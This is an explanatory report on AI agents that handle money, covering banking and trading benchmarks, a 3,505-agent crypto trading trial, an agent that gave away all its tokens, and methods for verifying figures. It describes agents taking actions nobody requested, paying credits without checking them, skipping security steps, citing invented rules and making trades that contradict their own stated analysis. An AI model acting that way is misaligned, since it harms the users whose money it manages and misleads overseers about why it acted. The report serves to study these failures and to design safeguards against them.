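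τ-Banking applies the measure to customer service at a simulated bank. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, describe 97 tasks in which the agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, while it searches 698 documents for the bank's rules. A task needs 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33. In one, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open, so an agent that takes the requests in the order given will fail.

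A program marks each attempt by checking whether the bank's database ends in the correct state, so an agent can't pass by merely telling the customer it has made the change. A duplicate credit or a wrong amount in the database would fail the task, although the pass rate doesn't count these errors separately. Extra actions can fail it too. *τ-knowledge* (2026), from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, gives the example of an agent that correctly orders a replacement card but also files a fraud dispute nobody requested.

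The check covers only the result, so it may miss unsafe steps taken to reach the right answer. An agent could skip a security check and still pass if skipping it made no difference to the database.

In March 2026, the best model was GPT-5.2, with a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. In Sierra's later run, GPT-5.5 reached a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%, which corresponds to 20 of the 97 tasks.

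Those two figures also imply that the tasks differed greatly in difficulty for the model. If every task had a 37.4% chance of success, pass^4 would be only about 2%. If the model always solved a fifth of the tasks and had a 22% chance on each of the rest, both figures would be close to the ones Sierra measured. A bank could use such results to decide which kinds of request to automate, provided it tests each kind often enough.

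The newest scores are higher. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a separate run of the test, Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The ranking does not include pass^4, so consistency may not have improved as much as average success. Some of the difference from Sierra's results could also come from how each organisation ran the test.

Even when Shi and colleagues put every necessary document in the prompt, the best model's pass^1 was only 39.7% and its pass^4 was 26.8%. Some agents also believed customers too readily. In one task, a customer claimed that the bank had approved a dispute and asked for the money, but the bank's system showed that the dispute was still under review. Many agents paid the credit without checking. Software could block that payment by reading the dispute's status from the database.

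### Which tests measure accumulation

In two simulations outside accounting, agents' early decisions also have lasting effects. *YC-Bench* has agents run a small company, hiring staff and choosing contracts. Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average final funds, at $1.27 million. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. The scratchpad was the only way for an agent to keep information after the harness cut older text from its context.

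*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) tested agents that managed an investment portfolio over many rounds. The agents' trades systematically failed to follow their own stated analysis, in both a year of historical data and four weeks of trading with simulated money. The accounting agents failed in a similar way when they found a discrepancy and then left it out of the final entry. A reviewer who reads only the analysis could approve a sound plan and miss a trade that contradicts it.

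The benchmarks differ both in how far an early error can travel and in how they treat it:

| Benchmark | How far an early error can spread | Does one wrong figure fail the task? |
|---|---|---|
| AccountingBench | From month to month | No, the score is the gap from the accountant's balances |
| *YC-Bench* | Through the life of a simulated company | No, the score is the money left at the end |
| *CLQT* | From one trading round to the next | No, it scores several aspects of the process |
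| *FrontierFinance* | Within one spreadsheet | Usually not, because it gives partial credit |
| TaxCalcBench | Within one tax return | Yes |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Within one assignment | Only if it costs more than 5% of the points |
| τ-Banking | Within one conversation | Yes, if it leaves the database wrong |
| DualEntry's benchmark | Within one task | Yes, if it makes the final answer wrong |

Only the first three benchmarks measure error accumulation over a long period. TaxCalcBench, τ-Banking and similar tests include the effects of errors within a task, but each task starts from clean data. DualEntry's headline score is an average over separate tasks, so it can't show what a ledger would look like after a year.

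The difference matters even if a model never gets worse. Suppose an agent posts 1,000 entries a month with 92% accuracy and nobody corrects its mistakes. Its average accuracy stays at 92%, but the ledger contains 80 wrong entries after one month and 960 after twelve. If some of those errors also cause the agent to make more mistakes in later months, the total will be higher.

A long test can't separate these two effects unless it also includes runs that start from correct books. Penrose could have run each month twice, starting once from the model's own ledger and once from the accountant's. If 3% of June's new entries were wrong in the first run and 1% in the second, the errors from earlier months would have tripled the error rate. The comparison would also show how much a company gains by having an accountant correct the ledger before the agent starts a new month.

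## Agents handling real money: a large trading trial and a documented loss

Few operators have published detailed records of agents that handled real money. One of the fullest comes from DX Terminal Pro, a trial in early 2026 in which thousands of agents traded crypto tokens with their users' funds. Fixed software kept the trades within set limits, but agents still acted on rules they had made up, and most accounts lost money. The best-documented accident happened a few days before the trial began, when an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away all its tokens after a restart.

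### A market of 3,505 agents

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a trading trial that ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users deposited ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into 3,505 vaults, which are blockchain accounts that a program controls. An agent ran each vault and could trade 12 memecoins, tokens that have no business behind them and trade on popularity. Users could set preferences, pause the agent and withdraw unspent ether, but they couldn't choose ordinary trades themselves.

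All the agents used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight thinking model from July 2025. The harness called the model about every five minutes for each vault, or 7.5 million times in total. About 4% of these calls led to an action on the blockchain, resulting in roughly 300,000 actions and about $20 million in trading volume. The longest-running agents made more than 6,000 decisions in a row, each starting from the holdings left by earlier decisions.

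Barton and colleagues work at DX Research Group, the company that built and ran the market. They therefore had complete logs, but also an interest in showing that their system was reliable.

### From a user's instruction to a settled trade

If a user wanted to sell half of a token once it had fallen by 20%, the instruction went through these steps:

1. The user saved the instruction on the blockchain, along with settings from 1 to 5 for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification.
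2. Before each decision, a program built a prompt from the instruction, the settings, current prices, the vault's balances and the agent's recent tool calls.
3. The model had to reply with exactly one tool call, which could be buy, sell or observe (do nothing).
4. Software checked the call and rejected it if it was malformed, named a token outside the list or broke a limit.
5. If the call passed, software sent the trade to the vault's contract, the program on the blockchain that could carry it out.
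6. A log stored the prompt, the model's reasoning, the tool call, the result of the checks and the outcome.

Some of the controls were only text in the prompt, while others were code that the model could not override:

| Control | Form | If the model's call goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-size setting from 1 to 5 | Text in the prompt | The trade can still go ahead |
| The user's written strategy | Text in the prompt | The trade can still go ahead |
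| Largest trade, set between 5% and 100% of available ether | Code | Software blocks the trade |
| Largest acceptable gap between the expected and actual price | Code | Software blocks the trade |
| List of permitted tokens | Code | Software blocks the trade |
| Ban on withdrawals by the agent | Permissions in the vault's contract | The contract refuses |

The trade-size setting was text in the prompt, while the limit on the largest trade was enforced in code. Agents spent about 2% of their available ether on a trade at the lowest trade-size setting and about 95% at the highest, so the prompt text worked well on average. But only the coded limit could stop an agent from spending more than its user wanted, and it had no effect when set to 100%.

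Hard limits also can't check the reason for a trade. If an agent sells because of a rule that doesn't exist, the sale still passes as long as the token, amount and price are acceptable.

### Invented rules and misread numbers

Such sales were common before launch. Barton and colleagues revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks, testing versions on groups of agents and on 3,000 saved market situations. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning, so some of the rates below depend on its labels.

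In these tests, 57% of decisions to sell cited invented rules, such as a "Hierarchy rule #2". The prompt included the agent's previous decisions, so the agent could use a rule it had invented earlier to justify its next trade, and it paid a fee each time it followed the rule. This resembles self-conditioning, although the harness also presented the old decisions in a way that made them look like precedents. After the developers removed legal-sounding wording, told the model that its past decisions were not precedents and forbade it to invent rules, the share fell to 3%.

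The problem returned when the agents traded with real money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a follow-up from September, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report fabrication in 13.3% of live trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. Among decisions to do nothing, the fabrication rate stayed between 41% and 54%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3%, which covered only sales, but they show that a prompt that did well in tests had not eliminated fabrication. The prompt didn't change during the 21 days, so a better prompt can't explain the fall among trades.

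Agents also treated rough guidance as exact rules. For each level of trading activity, one version of the prompt suggested a minimum share of turns on which to do nothing. The developers meant this as loose pacing, but agents at level 5, which was meant to be the most active, traded on only 8.3% of turns, compared with 12.9% at level 4 and 10.7% at level 3. The intended order returned when the developers replaced the numbers with comparisons. In another case, some agents read "allocate up to 33%" as a target and kept trading to get back to it. A payment agent told to accept late fees of up to $500 could similarly treat $500 as the normal fee.

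The position of a sentence also mattered. In one version, "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and only 3% of the reasoning samples mentioned it. When the developers moved it to the first paragraph, 74% did. A mention doesn't prove that the fee changed the decision, but many agents became reluctant to trade. Fees were the leading reason for 32.5% of decisions to do nothing, and that share fell below 10% after the developers put the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%.

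A similar problem affected urgent instructions from users. The prompt gave them priority over general advice about pacing, but the advice came first, and it still caused 68.6% of the decisions to do nothing. The developers had to put the exception before the rule. An agent told "never pay early, except to get a discount" may therefore behave differently from one told about the discount first.

### One misreading in thousands of accounts

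All the agents used the same model and prompt template, so a single misunderstanding could affect many accounts at once. The market regularly eliminated its smallest token and compensated its holders. In a test before launch, the price of the DOGPANTS token crashed as its elimination approached. Agents responded to the crash by placing 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding the token could have paid better. The prompt had described the falling price more prominently than the compensation. After the developers reversed this emphasis, agents in the affected group had 78.0% of their money invested, up from 42.9%.

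Similar waves occurred in the live market. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. The agents couldn't communicate, but each purchase raised the price and volume that other agents saw. Barton and colleagues think the shared model and prompt probably strengthened the effect, though they couldn't isolate a single cause.

A limit on each account would not prevent this, because each trade can be small and valid. An operator that runs one agent for thousands of customers would also need to watch the total across accounts.

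### What the 99.9% figure measures

The first paper's most prominent result, a settlement success rate of 99.9%, covers only trades that had passed the software's checks and gone to the blockchain. If agents had proposed 400,000 trades and the software had rejected 100,000 of them as invalid, the rate could still be 99.9%. Barton and colleagues counted rejected calls separately but did not publish the number. Outsiders can inspect the settled trades on the public blockchain, but not the rejected calls, which never reached it. The follow-up paper describes the 99.9% as "single-source internal".

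The same number appears in a separate internal test, in which models had to construct an ordinary token swap on Ethereum:

| Set-up | Correct transactions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 87% | 13% |
| Claude 4.6, March 2026 | 96% | 4% |
| Claude 4.6 with the improved harness | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The newer model made about two thirds fewer errors, and adding the harness removed nearly all the rest. Barton and colleagues credit the harness's improvement to response validation and execution guards. But a check alone can only reject a wrong transaction. The success rate rises only if the model tries again or the software supplies the right value. The harness also included retry rules and up-to-date account data, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these parts. The paper doesn't give the number of trials. Models released since March may do better than 96% without the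 harness.

Settlement also doesn't show whether a trade was wise. The follow-up paper reports a median return of 0.492, so the typical vault lost about half its value. Only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Together, users withdrew 92% of the ether they deposited, so some large vaults probably did much better than the typical one or withdrew money without trading it.

A correctly executed trade can lose money, so these losses don't measure execution errors. The 2.3% fee alone came to about $460,000 on $20 million of volume, and an agent that bought a token and sold it at the same price lost about 4.5%.

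### Faults in the software around the model

DX Research Group started a second group of agents in June 2026. Most traded with $10,000 of pretend money at live prices, and a few used real money. By mid-August they had completed 231,638 turns. Unlike the agents in the first trial, they could borrow to trade, so the exchange could close a position by force (liquidation) once its losses had used up too much of the deposit.

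Some of the faults were in conventional software. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 newly opened positions had no automatic exit to limit their losses, because the system had reached a quota for such orders and did not retry. The trades looked complete because the positions themselves had opened successfully. Barton and colleagues recommend a single operation that either opens the position and sets the exit or does neither. A payment system has the same problem if it sends the money and then fails to record the ledger entry.

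In one of the group's tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection showed success. The error message was inside an apparently normal response, so software that checked only whether the request had gone through would have treated these calls as completed. A deterministic layer that relies on such a check can therefore repeat the same mistake every time.

The second group also allows a direct comparison of advice and enforcement. The developers required the model to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents stated the figure in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they didn't choose smaller positions as a result. Of the positions with a stated figure, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. The calculation probably didn't cause the difference, since agents tended to state the figure when they were already trading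 aggressively. Barton and colleagues estimate that a fixed rule to close each position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved results by an average of 0.39% per position. That would have reduced the losses without making the agents profitable.

Newer models did not choose better trades. Barton and colleagues replayed 280 saved decisions three times each at a temperature of 0.6, without letting the models stay out of the market. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of token or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. These changes did not measurably worsen results, because all the models' choices were about as good as chance.

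Old information also caused problems. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Lobstar Wilde, by contrast, had lost a fact that was still true.

### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

Lobstar Wilde was an experimental agent with its own social media account and a crypto wallet that held $50,000 at the start. Its developer, Nik Pash, explained the accident on his blog. Writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, he traces it to a software fault several hours before the transfer:

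1. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent knew this from its conversation history but never wrote it to a file.
2. The agent produced a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters, the most that the model's provider accepted. The call stayed in the history, which the harness sent with every request, so the provider rejected each new request as well.
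3. The harness, a program called OpenClaw, normally prompts the agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation. Shortening needs a working call to the model, so it failed too, and nothing was saved.
4. Pash started a new session. The agent's saved files were still there, but the conversation was gone from its context.
5. At Pash's request, the agent read records of its earlier conversations. It rediscovered its habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who asked for money. It did not rediscover how many tokens it already held.
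6. A user asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in the currency of the Solana blockchain, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and then checked its balance. It assumed that all 52 million tokens came from the purchase and sent them to the user.

The mistake was to treat a balance as the size of a purchase. The balance and all the calculations were correct, the recipient was the intended one, and the blockchain carried out a valid transfer, which would have counted as a success in DX Terminal Pro's settlement rate. A model with perfect arithmetic or fully repeatable output could have made the same mistake.

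The harness made the mistake possible by keeping a fact about money only in the conversation. A record of purchases and balances in ordinary software would have survived the restart. DX Terminal Pro came closer to this, because its software added the vault's balances to every prompt, along with each token's average purchase price and the time since the agent had bought it. Its agents also had no permission to send tokens to strangers.

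Pash had told the agent to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. This soft instruction is the only one on accuracy that he is known to have given.

### Was it a decimal error?

Other accounts gave different causes. ForkLog quotes a social media user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52.439 million because it misread a raw number from a programming interface. The theory is plausible because such errors do happen with token amounts, and 52,439 tokens would have been worth about 4 SOL.

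But the theory works only if the amount after the error happened to match the agent's entire holdings. Pash's account explains why the agent sent everything. He also had access to the agent's records, which whoever proposed the theory apparently did not. His version is therefore more likely, although it comes from the person responsible for the agent.

The OECD's database of AI incidents contains a third version, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). According to its AI-generated summary, the agent made the transfer because it misread a request for a small donation. On Pash's account, the agent understood the request but misread its own balance, so a better understanding of requests would not have prevented the transfer. This difference matters to anyone who uses the database to decide what to fix.

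### How much money the agent lost

Reports of the loss range from $40,000 to $450,000, mainly because they measure different things:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $250,000 | The value the agent gave in its own post |
| About $441,000 | The market price at the time multiplied by the number of tokens, according to SolanaFloor |
| About $450,000 | Pash's estimate |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient reportedly got by selling the tokens within about 15 minutes |
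| Almost $550,000 | The value of the same number of tokens later, after the price had risen |

The larger figures assume that someone could sell 52 million tokens without moving the price, but there were too few buyers. The recipient's sale pushed the price down and brought in only about $40,000, or 9% of the $441,000. The agent would probably have had the same difficulty selling them that day, so $40,000 is a better estimate of the cash it gave up.

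The accident attracted attention, trading in the token increased, and the agent's share of the fees made up for its loss. Pash reports that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of that day. SolanaFloor mentions speculation that the affair was a publicity stunt. Blockchain records can confirm the transfer and the sale, but not the reason for them. A company that sent $450,000 in dollars to the wrong account would have had no such fees to offset the loss.

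### Checks that would have stopped the transfer

A cap on each transfer would have been the simplest protection. The agent's earlier gifts were worth a few hundred dollars each, so a $500 cap would have allowed them and blocked the mistaken transfer, which was about 1,400 times as large as intended. A dollar cap requires a reliable price for the token, which is harder to get for a new memecoin than for ordinary currency. A cap on the number of tokens avoids that problem but needs updating as the price changes.

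Software could also have calculated the size of the purchase by subtracting the balance before it from the balance after. At the price implied by SolanaFloor's figures, $320 would have bought about 38,000 tokens, so the balance would have risen from, say, 52,000,000 to 52,038,000. This method fails if other tokens arrive between the two readings, which could easily happen because strangers can send tokens to the wallet.

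The most direct solution is to take the amount from the receipt for the purchase. The software would store the number of tokens bought and pass it to the transfer, so the model would never have to work it out from a balance. This would have corrected the amount but not the choice of recipient, so a cap would still be useful.

Pash recommends checking the balance before and after each transaction. But the agent can overlook this recommendation if it is only a note in the agent's files, so software has to compare the figures and refuse the transfer if they don't match.

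### Other agents with real money

Alpha Arena, a contest run by Nof1 in October and November 2025, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. Nof1's own account, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, describes errors from trials before and during the contest. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt stated the order, and so mistook falling prices for rising ones. Listing the oldest price first solved the problem. Models also behaved inconsistently when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing.

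In one trial, a small Qwen3 model bought at 4,463.70 and planned to sell after a gain of 0.5%. It wrote the target price as 4,477.47 instead of about 4,486. When the price moved, the model detected that its two figures disagreed but did not resolve which was right, and it kept the position instead of taking the profit.

A trade that Nof1 published in detail contains a smaller discrepancy. Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 per bitcoin and planned to sell if the price fell to $106,361, so the possible loss was $1,032 before fees. Claude recorded the risk as $997, and the harness still showed that figure nearly 16 hours later, when the trade was about to close. The price rose and the trade made a profit, so the error caused no loss. Software could have avoided the error by calculating the risk from the actual purchase price.

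Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four of the six models lost money, and the worst lost 63%. All the models are now more than a year old.

In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its office. Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up almost all its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees also talked Claudius into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss. A rule in the checkout software against selling below cost would have prevented those sales, whatever Claudius had agreed to.

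A more recent case comes from Andon Labs, a company whose agent runs a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's report that the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Each order could have had a correct price, a real supplier and a total within budget. The ordering software would have needed a record of the café's equipment and a rule linking ingredients to equipment to reject the eggs automatically.

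### How often such errors happen

None of these cases shows how often agents make costly mistakes. Calculating a rate would require the number of transfers that agents made without an accident, which nobody has published. One known accident is compatible with an error rate of one in 10,000 transfers or one in 100 million.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Lobstar Wilde made its mistake on a public blockchain and then joked about it to thousands of followers. A company whose agent pays a supplier twice can ask for the money back and has little reason to tell anyone else. Small errors, such as the $35 discrepancy in Claude's bitcoin trade, may go unnoticed.

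Larger studies can provide error rates, but only for the errors they look for. *FIDES-Live* (2026) examined 7,609 account-rounds, in each of which an agent managed one account for one round of trading. The agents traded with pretend money at real market prices. Failed trades and accounting errors did not occur together, so a company that monitored only failed trades could miss the accounting errors.

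DX Terminal Pro comes closest to providing an error rate for agents trading real money. Its logs link each user's instruction to the model's call, the software's decision and the final trade. Its operators could use these logs to count how many calls the software rejected and how many settled trades went against the user's instructions, but they have published neither number.

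## Checking the numbers before they are used

The software in DX Terminal Pro blocked trades that broke a limit, but it couldn't tell whether the figures behind a trade were right. To stop a wrong figure before money moves, a company has to check the figure itself. Some checks test only its form, some prevent slips in calculation or copying, and the most useful ones compare it with a record that the agent did not produce. For the first payment to Weber Pumpen, where the correct amount was $13,184.92, they would work like this:

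| Check | An error it stops | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output schema | The amount is "about 13,000" | The amount has two swapped digits |
| Calculation in code | The model multiplies 12,400.00 by 1.0850 incorrectly | The model gives the code the wrong exchange rate |
| Passing values by reference | A digit changes between the calculator and the payment call | The label stands for the price before the discount |
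| Comparison with independent records | The amount doesn't match the invoice and its terms | The invoice itself is wrong |

If there is no independent record to check against, a company can have a model answer several times and use the most common answer, or ask a model to judge the result. Both methods can help, but they are less dependable than checking against a good record.

### A schema fixes the form, not the value

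OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how software enforces a strict schema by turning it into a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as valid text. After each token, the software works out which tokens could come next under those rules and sets the probability of all others to zero. If a field must hold a number, the model cannot write a word there. Training alone brought a version of GPT-4o to 93% on OpenAI's test of complex schemas, and the constraint raised this to 100%. The output may still not match the schema if the model refuses the request, stops early, for instance at a length limit, or makes several tool calls at once.

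Here is a payment call that passes:

| Field | Rule in the schema | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor number | Text | V-2047 |
| Amount | A number | 13148.92 |
| Currency | USD, EUR or GBP | USD |
| Reference | Text | WP-1183 |

Every field is valid, but the supplier gets $36 too little. OpenAI itself warns that the values may still contain mistakes.

A strict schema helps most with models that often get the format wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested four families of models on a benchmark of tool calls. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and adding the schema didn't change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5.

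*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 21 models returned correct values as well as the correct format. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and a program compared every value in the answer with the correct one. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score. About 99% of its answers matched the schema, but only 80% of its values were right, and 47% of its answers were right in every field. No model got more than 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, or more than 67.2% on documents that software had converted from images.

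These scores probably understate what current agents can do with invoices, because the test switched off reasoning wherever possible and marked "United States" wrong when the expected answer was "American". But the gap between valid and correct answers is too large for these choices to explain fully. The team also works for a company whose own model was tested.

*ExtractBench* (2026) found that accuracy could fall when providers enforced large, complex schemas. One likely reason is that an enforced schema may require a value where a model free to choose its format could leave a difficult field empty. A payment schema should therefore allow "not found", so that the model doesn't have to guess an unreadable account number.

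### Calculating in code and passing values by reference

Running calculations in code removes arithmetic slips. *FinAcumen* (2026) describes an agent that answers financial questions and keeps intermediate results as variables in a running program. Before the agent can give its final answer, software checks whether the number appears in a calculation, a data lookup or a source document, and whether the units are compatible.

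Code also gives the same result each time. When *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* re-ran the last program from agents' numerical tasks, 4,971 of 5,009 runs reproduced the stored result, and the other 38 gave the same lines in a different order.

The model still decides what to calculate, and if it writes a new program for each payment, it can make a new mistake each time. Guglielmone Nemi (2026), in *Reducing Error Compounding in GenAI Systems*, recommends that a model write the code once and engineers then test it and stop changing it. This code can still fail, but its faults have a limited set of causes, such as a missing field, and recur with the same input, so engineers can find and fix them. For Weber Pumpen, a tested discount function could take an invoice number and a payment date and look up everything else.

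Copying is the other source of errors. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open-weight models to copy lists of decimals into a program. With 100 numbers, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied the whole list correctly in every run. With 300 numbers, none of the 2,200 runs produced a complete list. The numbers had up to 28 digits, the models are now old, and an output limit may have cut some runs short. The test is therefore weak evidence about copying a single amount, but it is a reason not to have a model write out a payment file with hundreds of lines.

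Passing values by reference avoids the problem, because the model writes only a label a few characters long, whether it stands for one amount or a year's ledger. Anthropic describes a similar method for sensitive data, in which the harness replaces a real value with a placeholder and puts the value back when the next tool call runs. This would also prevent the model from changing a digit in a bank account number, because it never sees the number.

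Reminding the model of the values it has is less effective. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) tested models on chains of function calls, where their most common mistakes were using a value they hadn't yet obtained or a wrong one. Results improved when each function also returned a list of all the values obtained so far. But the models still had to pick and copy the right one, and the list included any wrong values from earlier mistakes.

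Keeping values out of the prompt can also cause errors, because the model sometimes needs to see them. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* examined 24 tasks that agents got right with a simulator's full output but wrong with a short outline of it. In seven of them, the agent never saw the value it needed or misread the part it had selected.

### Most wrong answers are not arithmetic errors

If calculation and copying were the main problem, these measures would be enough. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, looked at 190 wrong answers from agents that analysed company reports, and assigned each one to the earliest cause of the error:

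| Cause | Share of the 190 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 76.3% | An agent used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the US had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6% |
| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 16.8% | An agent called 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations the majority |
| Figures that are not comparable | 4.2% | An agent divided a Caterpillar division's revenue by the wrong total |
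| Wrong or unavailable period | 1.6% | An agent compared Walmart's figure for 2025 with Tesla's for 2024 |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error | 1.1% | An agent calculated −27 + 21 = −6 and reported an increase of 6 |

A program that only redid the agents' arithmetic would have caught about two of the 190 errors. In the checker formula, c would be about 0.01, so an error rate of 1% would fall only to 0.99%. In the last example, the sum was right, but the agent described it incorrectly.

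The exact shares are uncertain because Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, assigned each answer to a category in a single call, and no person checked the labels. The evidence category is also very broad. But the labels would have to be badly wrong for arithmetic to be a leading cause. Payment agents may have a different mix of errors, particularly if they calculate discounts in their own text.

### How FinVerify reaches a verdict

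FinVerify is a program that checks such answers by combining a model with fixed rules:

1. A model reads the question, the evidence and the agent's work. For each number in the calculation, it records the company, period and unit, along with an exact quotation that contains the number.
2. Software looks for each quotation in the evidence. If the quotation isn't there or doesn't contain the number, the software discards it.
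3. Fixed rules decide which checks apply. Every numerical answer needs supporting evidence, for example, but a publication date matters only if the question sets a cut-off date.
4. Software runs those checks, which cover the evidence, dates, units, calculation and formula.
5. FinVerify accepts the answer only if it passes every check that applies. It rejects the answer if a check proves a violation, and abstains if the evidence is insufficient.

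The model cannot accept an answer itself or support it with an invented quotation. But it can attach the wrong period to a real quotation, and Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. *VeriFin* (2026), which describes an earlier system that FinVerify builds on, reports the same weakness. That system's solver, which tests whether a set of equations can all be true, is deterministic, but it will reach a wrong conclusion if a model has translated the question incorrectly.

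One question was about Texas Instruments' total current assets. The answer under test was $8,946 million, which FinVerify's model reconstructed as the sum of four figures from the company's report. All four figures were real, came from the right period and added up correctly. But the formula the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has five items, and the sum left out one of them, $4,804 million of inventory. The correct total was $13,750 million, so FinVerify rejected the answer.

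A payment system would need stricter rules than FinVerify's. Its solver allows a difference of one part in 10,000, or about $1.32 on the first Weber payment. It also accepts answers that are 100 times too large or too small, so that 5% and 0.05 count as equal, and leaves errors of scale to another check. In payments, reading cents as dollars makes an amount wrong by exactly a factor of 100.

### What FinVerify caught and missed

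Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an LLM judge, a model that read the evidence and accepted or rejected each answer. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and coverage is the share of answers that received a verdict.

| Answers checked | Checker | Precision | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Abstentions |
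|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers (167 right, 190 wrong) | FinVerify | 76.7% | 81.2% | 21 | 65 | 67 |
| | LLM judge | 56.4% | 99.7% | 120 | 12 | 1 |
| Filed company data (501 right, 99 wrong) | FinVerify | 99.8% | 99.3% | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| | LLM judge | 98.4% | 99.5% | 4 | 247 | 3 |
| Questions on a text and table (483 right, 117 wrong) | FinVerify | 89.0% | 86.2% | 49 | 46 | 83 |
| | LLM judge | 85.2% | 96.0% | 26 | 333 | 24 |

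On the agent answers, FinVerify accepted far fewer wrong answers than the judge. But it accepted only 90 of the 357 answers, and 21 of those 90 were wrong. A person would have had to review the other 267. FinVerify is useful for deciding which research reports to read closely, but much too unreliable for releasing payments. Guan and colleagues describe it as an aid to human review.

It did much better on the filed data, where it accepted only one wrong answer. The judge was almost as precise, but it rejected 247 of the 501 right answers.

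FinVerify succeeded there mainly because it had independent records. US companies file their accounts with the SEC in XBRL, a format that labels each number with its company, period, unit and meaning. FinVerify could check each answer against these numbers and the company's own formula for the total. For the questions on a text and table, it had only the same material as the answering model. It could test whether an answer was consistent with that material, but it often couldn't determine whether the model had used the right figures. It rejected only 25 of the 93 wrong numerical answers in that test and accepted 49.

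The judge did not have access to the filed records, so the comparison partly measures better information rather than a better method. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they developed the error categories on the same agent answers they later used for testing. They did not test each check separately, so it is unclear which checks matter most.

For a payment agent, independent records could include the purchase order, the supplier's confirmed bank details and the bank statement. A ledger entry that the agent posted is not independent, because it may contain the same mistake as the payment. In AccountingBench, the models could write the entries that made their accounts match the bank's records.

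### The right number for the wrong thing

Even a number that appears in a reliable record can be the wrong one to use. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, call this "right number, wrong account". (*NumTrace* and *FinVerify* share an author.) They asked three current models 540 questions about documents filed with the SEC. A program then checked separately whether each figure matched its source and whether it referred to the right company, item, period and unit. These are some of the errors it found:

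| What was wrong | Figure in the answer | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | 256 Take-Two shares, held by one firm in the Point72 group | 2,854,645 shares, held by the whole group |
| The period | $7,832 million of Microsoft debt, from a first-quarter report | $9,227 million, at the end of the financial year |
| The unit | $0.54 million of deferred pay at JPMorgan | $542 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra copied or calculated about 99% of their figures correctly, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so for 95%. Most of the claims that failed the check used a correct figure but applied it to the wrong thing. These errors made up 82% of Claude's failed claims, 77% of GPT's and 68% of DeepSeek's, or 6%, 5% and 15% of all the claims checked for each model.

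Agents had the most trouble with the total shares held by a group of related firms. About 91% of the figures they gave matched a source, but fewer than half referred to the right quantity. They often reported one firm's shares as the group's total, and a check that only looked for the number in the filing would have accepted those figures.

The same can happen with the two Weber Pumpen invoices. An agent might pay $13,525.12, the amount of the second invoice, under the reference of the first. A search of the supplier's records would find that amount, so the payment would seem correct. To catch the mistake, software has to use the invoice number in the payment call to find the invoice, then check that the supplier, currency and amount match it.

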